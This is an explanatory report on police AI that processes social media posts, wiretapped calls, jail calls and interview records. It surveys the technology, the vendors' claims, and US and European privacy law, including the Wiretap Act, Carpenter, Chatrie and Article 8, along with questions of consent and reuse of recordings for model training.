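# Police AI that reads social media posts, wiretaps and interrogation transcripts: how to judge its harms to privacy

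## What these systems take in and what they produce

Police forces, prisons and immigration agencies use artificial intelligence to analyze social media posts, phone calls, messages on seized phones, and records of police interviews. The software turns speech into text, picks out names and events, maps networks of people, and ranks calls or people by how much attention they seem to deserve. *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (Axios, 2026) calls this the second wave of police AI. The first wave was used on the streets and included drones, number-plate readers and gunshot detectors. Detectives use the second wave to analyze jail calls, interviews, old case files, and the account data that social media companies hand over under a warrant.

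These systems can harm privacy through both what they take in and what they produce. Police hold and search words that the speakers never meant for them, and the software makes new claims about those speakers, some of them false. *Source material* is the posts, calls, messages and interview records that go in. *Derived data* is whatever the system makes from them: transcripts, summaries, links, scores, and the weights (the learned numbers) of any model that a company trains on the source material.

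### An invented case

Suppose police suspect A of a robbery and tap A's phone. B, A's cousin, talks to A on several calls. C once posted a group photograph and tagged A in it. D, a witness, mentioned B in an interview with a detective but did not accuse B of anything.

Police suspect only A, but the file now includes four people. B and C are *associates*, people who enter the system only because of a link to someone else. B appears twice, by voice on the calls and by name in D's interview, so B may look more closely connected to the case than C, although neither source ties B to the robbery.

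### From collection to police action

The process has six steps: collection, transcription or translation, extraction of names and events, link analysis, scoring or alerting, and police action. Most commercial systems are closed to outsiders, but *Autocrime* (Madikeri, Motlicek and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail an open platform for intercepted calls, which a European Union research project built for police who investigate organised crime.

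In a *wiretap* (the interception of a communication as it happens, normally under a court order or warrant), the phone company delivers the audio and a table of who called whom and when. A wiretap captures both sides of every call. In the drug investigation that Madikeri and colleagues use as their example, police intercept 432 calls, some of them between two people whom nobody suspects. Such a call would occur if, for example, a friend borrowed a suspect's phone to call home. Social media posts come from public pages or through a warrant, and officers upload interview recordings themselves.

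Autocrime then transcribes the recording. It first cuts out the silences and, where both voices share one audio track, separates them (diarisation). A neural network turns each voice into a list of numbers, and the software treats recordings with similar numbers as coming from the same person. This lets police follow a suspect who changes phones, but it also means that B has a voice model on file before any detective has listened to B. Speech recognition then writes out the words, in any of seven languages. Every later step works from the transcript, so mistakes made at this stage affect those steps too.

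Extraction software picks out people, places and times, and Autocrime also sorts each call by topic (drugs, work, family and friends, money, meeting or other). Other software works out whom "he" or "she" refers to. In one example, Mark calls Paul and the transcript includes the line "I hear John is sick". John is not on the call, but the software adds him to the network as a third party. A person can therefore enter a police database because friends mentioned them in a conversation. D's interview adds B in much the same way.

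*Link analysis* is software that draws a network of people from calls, tags, mentions and shared events. In a simulated case that police practitioners scripted, Autocrime's chart of phone numbers had 115 points and 236 links. Its chart of voices and mentioned names had 127 points and 578 links. Several calculations then run on the chart:

- An influence score treats each link to a person as a vote, and a vote from an influential person weighs more. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.
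- Community detection looks for groups in which everyone has a link to everyone else. It merges two groups of size K when they share K − 1 members.
- Link prediction lists people who have no recorded contact with a given person but probably have had some.
- Matching across networks pairs a name from the phone calls with a username from social media, so that C's photograph and B's voice can end up on one chart.

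Suppose B and C both have links to A, but no call or post connects B with C. If the software infers from those links that B and C know each other, it has produced an *inferred association*. This is a claim that two people are connected, or that someone belongs to a group, which the system derived and nobody witnessed.

Scores and alerts determine what a human sees first. An *alert* is a message that a call, post or person deserves police attention. A *risk score* is a number or rank said to express how likely someone is to commit, suffer or be involved in a crime. *End-to-End Intelligence Gathering Part 3*, by SS8, an American company that sells interception systems to governments, lists some possible triggers for alerts: a changed SIM card, a border crossing, a meeting between two subjects, or a break in someone's habits. Each of these can happen for innocent reasons, and the number of false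 alerts depends on how rarely they are connected to crime.

Police action is the last step. A detective may listen to the recording, open a file on B, ask C for an interview, apply for another warrant or make an arrest. By then, several layers of processing separate the detective from what B said.

### What a language model adds

Older tools did less, and users could see what they did. A keyword search returned every document containing the keyword. A charting program such as i2 Analyst's Notebook drew a telephone network from call records. Investigators can ask for more from a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identified 15 tasks that such models could do for police in England and Wales within five years, several of which are already being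 trialled. They include summarising intelligence, translating interviews, drafting a witness statement from a transcript, searching several statements for passages that corroborate one another, and filling in risk assessments.

A model's training data does not contain A's phone calls, so many systems use retrieval. The investigator types a question, the software fetches passages from the archive that seem relevant, and the model uses them to write an answer, often with citations. SS8 gives the example of asking whether two subjects met near the port between nine and ten o'clock, which its platform translates into searches by place, time and relationship. SS8's *Lawful Intelligence Evolution with AI and Machine Learning* says an operator could also ask for a report summarising the relationships and hierarchy inside a criminal organisation, a request that already assumes the organisation exists.

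These systems differ most from keyword search in that they guess at intent. SS8's *Expanding capabilities for AI-powered voice analytics*, an advertisement feature, says that the company's software can tell casual or figurative mentions of "bomb" or "kill" from criminally meaningful ones. Suppose B tells A on the phone, "I'll kill him if he's late again." A keyword search flags the sentence, and the detective has to decide what it means. The newer software estimates B's state of mind. A correct estimate spares B a false alarm, which benefits privacy, but if the software wrongly classifies the remark as a threat, the detective starts from that classification.

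Like a keyword search, these tools can miss a passage, but they can also make one up. Calder and colleagues report that when Hertfordshire Constabulary tried out a tool that drafts witness statements, one draft described a woman as "of average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described her. Retrieval makes such inventions rarer but does not rule them out. One expert quoted in 404 Media's *Cellebrite Is Using AI to Summarize Chat Logs and Audio* objected that often no one can trace an AI's conclusion back to its basis. Makers now address this by linking each finding to its source. The links help a careful detective catch an invented sentence, but they do little to reveal an omission, because a passage that the software missed has no link.

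### Three products on sale in 2026

What follows is what the makers say.

Genesis analyses data extracted from phones. It is made by Cellebrite, a company best known for software that copies the contents of seized phones. Cellebrite says that investigators can ask plain-language questions about more than 40 types of file, in over 120 languages, and that one user analysed 5,000 jail calls at once and found where a suspect said he had hidden a gun. Genesis works within a single case, while a sister product, Pathfinder, looks for connections between cases. At the general launch in June, Cellebrite (2026) reported more than 800 early users at 300 agencies and announced a setting that confines a search to the terms of the warrant. The company says investigators "can" switch it on, which suggests that they can also leave it off.

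SS8 sells Intellego XT for intercepts. The company says the software transcribes and translates calls as they come in, matches voices to stored profiles, raises alerts and charts relationships. In the launch notice for its newest analytics, SS8 promises insights "in minutes instead of days or weeks".

Veritone Assess reads case files. Veritone says the tool compares reports and witness statements with laws, manuals and checklists, builds timelines, and offers a chatbot that can take on the persona of a homicide detective. It might flag that nobody went back to a witness named in an early report, or that several witnesses disagree on an important detail, according to *How Veritone Assess is helping investigators move cold cases forward*, a promotional article on Police1, a trade site for officers. In the article, a Veritone employee says a human should verify all of the tool's output.

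These claims concern speed and reach, and none gives an accuracy rate. Independent reporting confirms that police are buying such tools. Axios reported that Anchorage, Alaska, approved a five-year, $375,000 contract for a similar tool called Closure. By January 2026, a start-up named Longeye was testing its system with 12 agencies, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026).

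### Posts, calls and interviews compared

Once transcribed, everything looks alike on a screen. The conditions under which people spoke were very different.

| Source material | Who spoke | Did they know police might listen? | Pressure on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | The account holder, and others who tag or comment | They could have guessed it for a public post; much less so for a private one | None from police, but an audience to amuse or impress |
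| Wiretapped calls | The suspect and anyone at the other end | No, since a wiretap depends on secrecy | None from police; the ordinary strains of family, money and work |
| Interview records | A suspect, witness, victim or person stopped in the street, in answer to an officer | Yes | Often heavy: an officer picks the questions, and the speaker may fear arrest or want to please |

Messages on seized phones and recorded prison calls fall between these sources. The messages resemble wiretapped conversations, except that police read them afterwards. The calls usually open with a warning that they are being recorded, though a prisoner may have no other way to call home.

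The differences between these sources affect both privacy and meaning. A post may be a boast or a song lyric. People on a tapped phone speak candidly but in shorthand, because they share references that the transcript doesn't explain. The interviewer and the person interviewed both shape an interview, and software that drafts the statement may also shape the account. Calder and colleagues warn that if police keep no record of the instructions given to the model, a court may ask whether the statement gives the officer's version of events or that of a young or vulnerable witness.

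Some products let police search all of this at once. According to a product description on Police1, Veritone Investigate searches social media posts and suspect and witness interviews together, either within one case or across all available data. A detective who types B's name could then get a single list containing C's caption, a remark from a private call and D's answer to a leading question, and nothing in the text itself would show the different circumstances in which each was written or said.

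### The case for using them

The best argument for these systems is the volume of data police have to process. Police forces told the Autocrime project that 50 to 80% of the work on a case goes into extracting basic information from raw data. Madikeri and colleagues use an example with 432 calls, which is not a large case. They estimate that sorting useful calls from useless ones by hand would take more than seven hours, and transcribing them more than 33 hours. A South Carolina sheriff told The Record, for *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence*, that it is not unusual to find a phone with a terabyte of data on it. His agency uses TimePilot, a tool that at least a dozen American agencies have adopted.

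The volume of material is the basis for the argument that investigators miss leads. Veritone's staff say that 500 jail calls might hold 30 seconds of pertinent talk. In Cellebrite's launch notice, a Louisiana sheriff's officer credits Genesis with finding 16 unidentified victims of sexual exploitation within 15 minutes, work he thought would have taken two weeks by hand. Results like that matter a great deal, even when the company reporting them is selling the product. Government Technology, writing about Longeye, reported that 83% of sexual assaults and 15% of murders in San Diego went unsolved in one year, and blamed detectives' lack of time to comb through evidence. These wider statistics are weaker support for the argument, because cases also fail when witnesses withdraw or when there was little evidence to begin with, and a search tool can't fix either problem.

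The third argument is fairness, and it is strongest for the defence. Prosecutors often hand over hours of recordings just before trial, and transcripts can add tens of thousands of dollars to a tight budget, as MIT Technology Review reported in *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024). The defence team in that article used JusticeText, which transcribes recordings automatically. AI could also help oversight. Alex Chohlas-Wood, once director of analytics at the New York City Police Department, observed in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (2026) that reforms require swamped public servants to scrutinise even more than they already do. Software that flags contradictions between witnesses may help clear a suspect as readily as convict one. TRULEO, in a piece on Police1, describes witness interviews run by its AI as "unaffected by fatigue or unconscious bias".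 The claim about fatigue is easy to believe, but Calder and colleagues point out that models absorb bias from their training text and may, for instance, choose "he" or "she" according to a person's job.

The volume argument holds for missed leads but not for false claims about people. Calder and colleagues give the example of a search through weeks of video for a person on a bicycle. The software may miss some frames, but without it nobody would have searched at all, so any frames it finds are a gain. But software that goes through calls could also wrongly connect B with the robbery, which wouldn't happen if nobody had time to go through them. The detective's lack of time hid the gun and the victims, but it also kept most of B's conversations private, and the software removes both effects.

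### Questions for anyone who judges such a system

Whoever has to judge one of these systems, from the bench or as a regulator, lawyer, police manager or citizen, can put these questions to it in order:

1. What legal authority did police have for each kind of material, and did it extend to B, C and D?
2. Did anyone consent, and may police reuse the material for a new purpose?
3. Did the system record the words correctly, and did it understand them?
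4. What supports each link between people, and did anyone witness it?
5. How many of the alerts and risk scores are wrong?
6. Does a lead from the software justify a stop, a search or an arrest?
7. Can the defence test the output as evidence in court?
8. What do police keep, correct and delete, and when?
9. Which lawful conversations and contacts do people give up for fear of being watched?
10. Which uses does the evidence support, and under what conditions?

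## Check the legal authority for each kind of material

The permission police need to collect someone's words depends on how they collect them. Suppose B says, "A was with me on Friday." American police need a special order from a judge to hear B say this on a tapped phone. If A is in jail and B says it on a call over the jail's phone, a recorded warning at the start of the call is usually enough. If B writes it in a public post, police need no permission. These rules still apply when a system searches all three sources together, so whoever judges the system has to trace each item back to the rule that allowed police to collect it.

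### Wiretaps

Congress wrote the main American rules in 1968, in Title III of a crime bill, which lawyers call the Wiretap Act. In its findings, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2023), Congress gave "the privacy of innocent persons" as a reason to require a court's approval when nobody on the call has consented. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, a judge may approve a wiretap only after finding all of the following:

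- There is probable cause to believe that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit one of the crimes on a statutory list.
- There is probable cause to believe that the wiretap will pick up conversations about that crime.
- Normal investigative methods have failed, or would probably fail, or are too dangerous.
- There is probable cause to believe that the phone has a connection with the crime, or that the suspect owns or commonly uses it.

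Probable cause means a fair probability, judged on the facts of the case. A wiretap order names the suspect, if police know who it is, and specifies the phone, the crime and the type of conversation. It lasts at most thirty days, and each extension needs a new application. In an emergency, such as an immediate danger of death, specially designated officers may start the wiretap first and apply for an order within 48 hours.

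Lawyers call the requirement about normal methods *necessity*, and police AI may make it harder to meet. The applicant must tell the judge which other methods police tried, or why those methods would probably fail. If a detective can use AI to search A's seized phone and thousands of jail calls in one afternoon, the judge can reasonably ask whether anyone did so before applying for a wiretap. The judge should also ask where the names in the application came from. The Justice Department's *Electronic Surveillance Title III Affidavits*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, requires the sworn statement supporting a wiretap application to identify the target subjects. If B is listed because software linked B to A, the judge needs to know that.

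### Minimisation when software processes every word

Every wiretap order must require *minimisation*, which means avoiding or limiting the interception of conversations unrelated to the investigation. Traditionally, an officer listened through headphones, stopped listening and recording when the talk turned to something like a child's birthday, and checked back now and again in case it had turned to crime. In Scott v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a wiretap in which federal agents had intercepted practically every call on a phone for a month, although only 40% of the calls concerned drugs. The Court held that the agents' conduct had only to be objectively reasonable in the circumstances, even if they had made no effort to minimise.

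An officer can't choose when to stop listening if a platform like Autocrime transcribes the whole call before anyone hears it. The Wiretap Act defines interception as the "aural or other acquisition" of a communication's contents. The 1968 text had only "aural", meaning by ear, and Congress added "or other" in 1986 when it extended the Act to electronic communications. That addition makes it hard to argue that B's call about the birthday isn't intercepted until a person listens to it.

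Software that transcribes the birthday call, labels it "family" and locks it away may expose less of B's life than an officer who listens for two minutes before switching off, but only if the label is right and the call is really out of reach. If detectives can still search the transcript, the software has not minimised the intrusion.

The statute does let police record first and minimise as soon as practicable afterwards if people speak in code or a foreign language and no expert is reasonably available. Software that translates calls as they come in makes it unclear when this exception applies. If the software counts as an expert, police who have it can no longer use the exception to record everything. If it doesn't count, they may record whole conversations in Urdu that they would have had to stop recording in English, and then translate them with the software. A court should be wary of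 an agency that relies on the software to understand the calls but says it had no expert when the duty to minimise arose.

A judge can settle much of this in advance, since the statute already allows the judge to require progress reports. In the order, the judge could specify whether software may process a call before anyone has minimised it. The judge could also keep transcripts, voice models and links from unrelated calls out of the searchable archive, and require a person to check a sample of what the software labelled unrelated.

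### Sharing what a wiretap picks up

Police face a looser test once they have the calls. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for disclosure and use of intercepted wire, oral, or electronic communications*, an officer may use the contents of a lawfully intercepted call, or pass them to another officer, as far as this is "appropriate to the proper performance" of official duties. If a call reveals a different crime from the one in the order, police may still use it in an investigation, and need a judge's approval only to present it in testimony. They may also share calls with foreign police, and with federal intelligence and immigration officials when the contents include foreign intelligence. The rules for civil lawsuits are stricter. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Disclosure Of Intercepted Communications In Civil Litigation*, the government generally needs a court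 order before it discloses calls in a civil case. Congress did not address whether "official duties" include keeping calls in a permanent database or training a model on them.

The sharing rules also leave a gap for link analysis. They apply to a call's "contents", which the Act defines as information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". A transcript or an AI summary plainly qualifies. In 1986 Congress removed the identity of the speakers and the existence of the call from the definition. A basic network chart needs only the fact that B called A, which therefore has less protection than what B said.

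B may never find out about any of this. The judge must have notice served on the people named in the order within ninety days after the wiretap ends, although a judge may postpone it for good cause. Other people on the calls get notice only if the judge decides that justice requires it.

### Prison calls and conversations with lawyers

Almost none of these rules apply to recorded prison calls, for either of two reasons. First, intercepting a call requires a "device", and the Act's definition excludes telephone equipment that a law enforcement officer uses "in the ordinary course of his duties". Courts have applied this exception to jails and prisons that routinely record calls. Second, the Act permits interception when one party consents, and courts generally infer consent when a prisoner hears or reads a warning and makes the call anyway. In United States v. Hammond (2002), a federal appeals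 court accepted both arguments for calls from a federal prison and let the FBI use the recordings without a wiretap order.

Under these exceptions, police don't have to show probable cause or necessity, or minimise what they intercept, and the thirty-day limit does not apply. A detective can therefore lawfully hold 5,000 jail calls for Cellebrite's Genesis to analyse at once. The exceptions may still have limits. A court could ask whether it is "ordinary" for a jail to build a voice model of everyone who answers a prisoner's call. That exception also covers only officers, and a private company that runs a jail's telephones may not count as one, so a jail that uses such a company has a stronger argument if it relies on consent. Some states require consent from everyone on a call, so the warning to B matters as much there as the warning to A.

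Confidential calls between lawyers and clients are privileged, so prosecutors generally cannot use them. Jails usually avoid recording these calls by keeping a list of lawyers' phone numbers, but these lists can fail. In 2015 The Intercept analysed leaked records of more than 70 million calls from Securus, a large prison telephone company, and found at least 14,000 recorded conversations between prisoners and lawyers. Securus replied that it had found no evidence of such calls being recorded without the knowledge and consent of the people on them. In 2019 a federal judge in Kansas found that prosecutors had obtained recordings of calls between lawyers and clients at a private detention centre in Leavenworth.

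Under the Wiretap Act, a privileged conversation stays privileged when it is intercepted. But privilege protects the client mainly in court, and the harm can come earlier. Suppose A tells a lawyer on the jail phone that a neighbour can confirm an alibi. Software may transcribe the call, pick out the neighbour's name and add it to a chart. A detective who types a question about A can then come across the alibi without looking for it. An auditor should compare the archive's call log with an up-to-date directory of lawyers, because the jail's own exclusion list will lack any number the jail forgot to exclude.

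### Carpenter, Chatrie and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, is the main constitutional protection for messages and posts stored by a company. Since Katz v. United States (1967), police action has generally counted as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police then usually need a warrant, which must be based on probable cause and describe specifically what they may search.

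The *third-party doctrine*, which comes from two Supreme Court cases, removes constitutional protection from some information that people give to companies. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), it held the same for the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled. The Court reasoned that the customers had given the information to the companies voluntarily and had taken the risk that it would reach the police.

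Carpenter v. United States (2018) made an exception to the third-party doctrine for location records. Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records on Timothy Carpenter. The company logged his phone's location whenever it connected to a mast, on average 101 times a day, but only to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held by five votes to four that obtaining these records was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that they revealed far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and that Carpenter had not truly shared them, since nobody can use a mobile phone without producing them.

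Roberts called the decision "a narrow one", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Cell signal* reported, and he expected the third-party doctrine to keep covering the great majority of investigations. Lexipol's *Carpenter v. United States, S.Ct. (2018)* questioned whether the decision's effect would be so limited. Alito's dissent in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) also questioned this, and it rejected the ruling's basis. He argued that an order to produce documents is not a search, because no officer enters anyone's home or goes through anyone's papers. He also argued that Carpenter was objecting to a search of records that belonged to the phone company.

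Eight years later, the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the exception much further. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which requires a company to disclose which phones were near a given place at a given time. Google had the data because its Location History feature logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

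The warrant set out a three-step search. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside that area. Police then chose three, and Google gave their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

On 29 June 2026 six of the nine justices held that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan answered that even a single trip, such as one to a psychiatrist or a political rally, can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment applies whatever the amount of information. She noted that police in Katz had recorded only 18 minutes of talk.

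The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Location History, a feature that most Google users do without. Kagan replied that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires a similar choice. She wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared Location History to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them.

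Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result on property grounds. Google's terms called the data "your" information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch considered it one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment explicitly protects.

Alito dissented again, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of his opinion. He argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given his location to a company that used it for advertising, just as the customer in Miller had shared information with his bank. He added that Carpenter had protected a week or more of someone's movements, while these police had asked for two hours around a public place. He also saw no stopping point, and asked whether police would soon need a warrant for Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He called the decision advisory because Google had ended this kind of search in July 2025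 by moving Location History onto users' own devices, and because he thought the evidence would stay in the case anyway, since police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the court of appeals, which must consider probable cause and particularity at each of the three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held at least the second and third steps unconstitutional because the warrant let officers decide whose data to open next. Police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted. Jackson's objection would also apply to a warrant that let police follow a link chart from A's account to the accounts of the people the software ranked closest to A.

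### How far the reasoning reaches

Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) calls the case "a massive victory for digital privacy". The privacy scholar Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, agrees that the decision dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine. The law firm WilmerHale, which filed a brief in the case for neither side, is more cautious in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). It thinks the opinion lays the groundwork for protecting many kinds of stored data, but points out that the holding covers only location and that *Smith* and *Miller* are still good law.

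Private messages have the best claim to protection. Kagan argued that location data was like emails, which only makes sense if emails are already private. A direct message from B to A is at least as personal as an email. Drafts, private photographs and cloud backups of chats have much the same claim.

The argument is weaker for records of who contacted whom. Smith left dialled numbers unprotected, and Kagan repeated that there is "a world of difference" between them and a log of someone's movements. That distinction is not entirely convincing because, as TeachPrivacy objects, telephones and banks were also indispensable in the 1970s, and their customers were no more eager to share information with the police. A defence lawyer could add that dialled numbers are far more revealing than they were in 1979, since software can now use them to map a person's social network. For now, though, the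 contact records used in link analysis are largely outside the Fourth Amendment, and police can obtain them under weaker statutory rules.

The majority's reasoning does not cover public posts. The majority found that Chatrie had not shared his location in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see it, whereas a person who posts in public does want others to see the post.

Neither case deals with analysis after collection, either. The justices asked whether police conducted a search when they obtained the records, and Kagan quoted an old rule that a search "is good or bad when it starts". The rule stops police from justifying an unlawful search by what they found. But it also makes it harder for C to argue that a lawful search became unlawful because new software later inferred something intimate from the results.

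### Four ways to reach a post

Police may read a *public post* like anyone else. One argument against collecting posts in bulk can still be made after Chatrie, because the Court was troubled by cheap surveillance that reaches back in time and covers everyone. Software that gathers years of public posts from a whole city fits that description, and no team of officers could have read them all. But a court would have to go well beyond Chatrie to accept the argument, because the phone users in that case had not published anything.

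Officers can get into a *private account* by posing as someone else. The Supreme Court has long held that people who confide in a false friend bear the risk of betrayal, and lower courts have applied the rule to social media. In Commonwealth v. Carrasquillo (2022), a Boston officer with an undercover Snapchat account sent the defendant a friend request, which he accepted. Massachusetts's highest court held that watching the video he then posted was not a search, though it left open a different result on other facts. In the false-friend cases, courts assumed one informer who hears what one person chose to tell. If police feed everything visible to the account into a link chart, they also collect information about the defendant's other friends, who never accepted the officer's request.

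Police can also buy *data from brokers*, companies that collect and sell personal information. Solove's answer to whether they can still do so without a warrant after Chatrie is "Maybe". The opinion contains wording that supports each side. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the information, and nobody demands anything in a voluntary sale. Her final holding, however, is that police invade the user's privacy when they "access" Location History, and a buyer gets access. The second reading fits her reasoning better, because the user's expectation of privacy is the same whether the police paid or served an order. Neither reading gives much protection to public posts that a broker has copied.

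Police need a warrant to get *private messages* from the company that stores them. WilmerHale notes that a statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, already required this for stored content, though its text gives weaker protection to messages more than 180 days old. In United States v. Warshak (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for email of any age, and large providers generally insist on one. Chatrie strengthens Warshak's position. The constitutional basis matters because Congress can't repeal it.

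Police also generally need a warrant to search a seized phone, under Riley v. California (2014). In either case the warrant limits where they may look, so it matters whether someone has switched on a setting, like the one in Genesis, that confines a search to the warrant's terms. These rules don't apply if B shows police the messages that A sent, because the recipient of a message is free to hand it over.

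### Interviews

In the United States, the main rule comes from Miranda v. Arizona (1966). Before police question a suspect in custody, they must warn that the suspect has the right to remain silent, that anything said may be used in court, and that the state will provide a lawyer if the suspect wants one but can't afford it. If police skip the warning, prosecutors generally can't use the answers to prove their case. Custody means arrest or something close to it. Police don't have to warn a witness like D, who is free to leave, or, as a rule, a person they stop briefly in the street. Both kinds of conversation can still end up in the same database as a suspect's formal interview.

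Police in England and Wales follow Code C, made under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Before questioning suspects, officers must caution them, which includes warning them that it may harm their defence if they don't mention something they later rely on in court. Suspects in custody have a right to free legal advice. The code also sets rules on rest and breaks and requires an accurate record. When police interview a child or a vulnerable person, an appropriate adult, such as a parent or social worker, must normally be present. Separate codes cover audio and video recording.

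Both sets of rules cover pressure during the interview in some detail, but they contain little about what software may do with the recording afterwards. An officer who warns A that the answers may become evidence doesn't have to add that software will transcribe them, compare them with a thousand other interviews or make a model of A's voice. The rules also don't set a maximum error rate for automatic transcripts.

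A detective using the system can also miss a breach of the interview rules. Suppose an officer questions A in custody without a warning, and A names B. Prosecutors may be unable to use that answer to prove their case against A, but B's name is still in the transcript and can still generate leads. In United States v. Patane (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use a gun that police found through a voluntary statement made without full warnings. An interview record should therefore carry a label showing whether the person was a suspect or a witness, whether the officer gave a warning, and whether a lawyer or appropriate adult was present. The label should appear next to any sentence from the interview that a detective finds through a search.

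### The European baseline

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. It binds police in the United Kingdom as well as in the European Union. A state may interfere with the right only if the interference has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, which means that the gain to the investigation must justify the intrusion and that police should not use a more intrusive method where a milder one would do. American law applies a necessity test to wiretaps, but Article 8 applies one to every kind of source material.

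The European Court of Human Rights also looks separately at what the state does with information after collecting it. In Rotaru v. Romania (2000), it held that even public information can be part of private life when authorities systematically collect and store it. On that view, a police archive of C's public photographs needs a justification, even though anyone may look at them.

Amann v. Switzerland (2000) is even closer to B's position. A woman at the Soviet embassy in Bern telephoned a Swiss businessman to order a hair-removal device. The authorities intercepted the call, and a clerk made out an index card on him by hand, recording a contact with the embassy. The card linked two people on the basis of one innocent call. The Court found that intercepting the call violated Article 8, and that creating and storing the card did too, because Swiss law did not provide a clear enough basis for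 either.

### The rules applied to A, B, C and D

A, the robbery suspect, has the most protection under American law. Federal law lets states allow wiretaps for robbery, so a state judge could approve one if the state has its own wiretap statute and the judge makes all the required findings. The order would name A, who would normally receive notice afterwards. Police would need a separate warrant for A's private messages.

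Police can lawfully intercept B's calls to A although nobody suspects B of anything. B's main protection while the wiretap runs is minimisation, and B may never receive notice. If prosecutors later charge B, however, B may challenge the interception, because the Wiretap Act treats anyone who took part in an intercepted call as an "aggrieved person". B would have less protection if police read the same words in text messages on A's phone. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so B generally can't challenge a search of A's phone, even an unlawful one.

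The rules for C's photograph depend on who could see it. If it was public, police needed no legal authorization. If only friends could see it, police needed a warrant to get it from the company, unless a friend showed it to them or C had accepted an undercover officer's friend request. A had no say in any of this, even though C's tag identifies A.

D was a witness, so the Miranda rules did not apply to the interview, and police could lawfully write down what D said about B. American constitutional law gives B no way to object to being mentioned. In Europe, B could at least ask why police needed to store the remark and connect it to A.

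## Check consent and reuse for a new purpose

Suppose A is in jail awaiting trial and phones B, who hears a warning that the call is being recorded and stays on the line. The jail lawfully records the call. Two years later, the company that runs the jail's phones uses the recording to train a model, and a detective in another county uses the model to look for drug dealers. The rules that let the jail record the call don't settle whether either later use is acceptable.

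*Secondary use* means using material for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. It needs its own justification because the original justification is usually narrow. A judge who approves a wiretap weighs the need to investigate a particular crime against the privacy of the people on a particular phone. A jail records calls mostly to prevent escapes, smuggling and threats to witnesses. If a later use has nothing to do with those aims, nobody has yet considered whether it is worth the intrusion.

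The new purpose may even be to help people. LeoTech began marketing Verus, a tool that searches prison calls for keywords, in 2017. During the pandemic, at least three states used it to track outbreaks by searching calls for mentions of coronavirus, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Prisoners may well have benefited, but someone warned only that a call is recorded for security would not learn from the warning that health officials might want the recording.

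### Three things called consent

Agencies and companies use the word "consent" for three different things:

- **Being told.** A recorded message informs both people that the jail records the call. It doesn't ask them anything.
- **Agreeing to the recording.** Both people know about the recording and stay on the line, which American courts usually treat as agreement.
- **Agreeing to a later use.** Someone explains the use, such as training a model, and each person can refuse it without losing the call.

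The Wiretap Act's consent exception applies to interception, and the Act bans using the contents of a call only if someone intercepted the call illegally. So if B's agreement made the recording lawful, the Act does not require anyone to ask B again before training a model on it.

A lawyer for B could still argue that the agreement was limited. In Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co. (1983), an employee had accepted that her employer would monitor her sales calls, but the employer also listened to a personal call about another job. A federal appeals court held that consent to monitoring can be limited. The case was about which calls the employer could listen to, so a court would have to extend it to cover what a company does with a recording years later.

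In a newer line of cases, courts consider whose purposes the recording serves. In Ambriz v. Google (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google, which supplied the software that handled the calls. A federal judge in California let the case proceed partly because Google was able to use the calls to improve its own AI, and so looked more like a separate listener than a tool of the companies. A prison phone company that trains its own product on calls is in a similar position, although prisons have exemptions that Verizon lacks.

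European law gives consent a much smaller role. Under the directive that governs police data in the European Union, a person whom the authorities can order to comply has no genuinely free choice, so police normally need a statute that permits the processing. D, for example, agreed to talk to a detective about a robbery, but might have found it awkward to refuse to let anyone copy the recording into a training set.

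### Securus and the Texas prison calls

Securus, the prison telephone company whose call records leaked in 2015, began building AI tools from its archive of recorded calls in 2023. MIT Technology Review reported this in *An AI model trained on prison phone calls now looks for planned crimes in those calls* (December 2025). The company trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and has worked on others for particular states and counties. By then it had also spent about a year piloting its tools on live conversations, though it would not say where.

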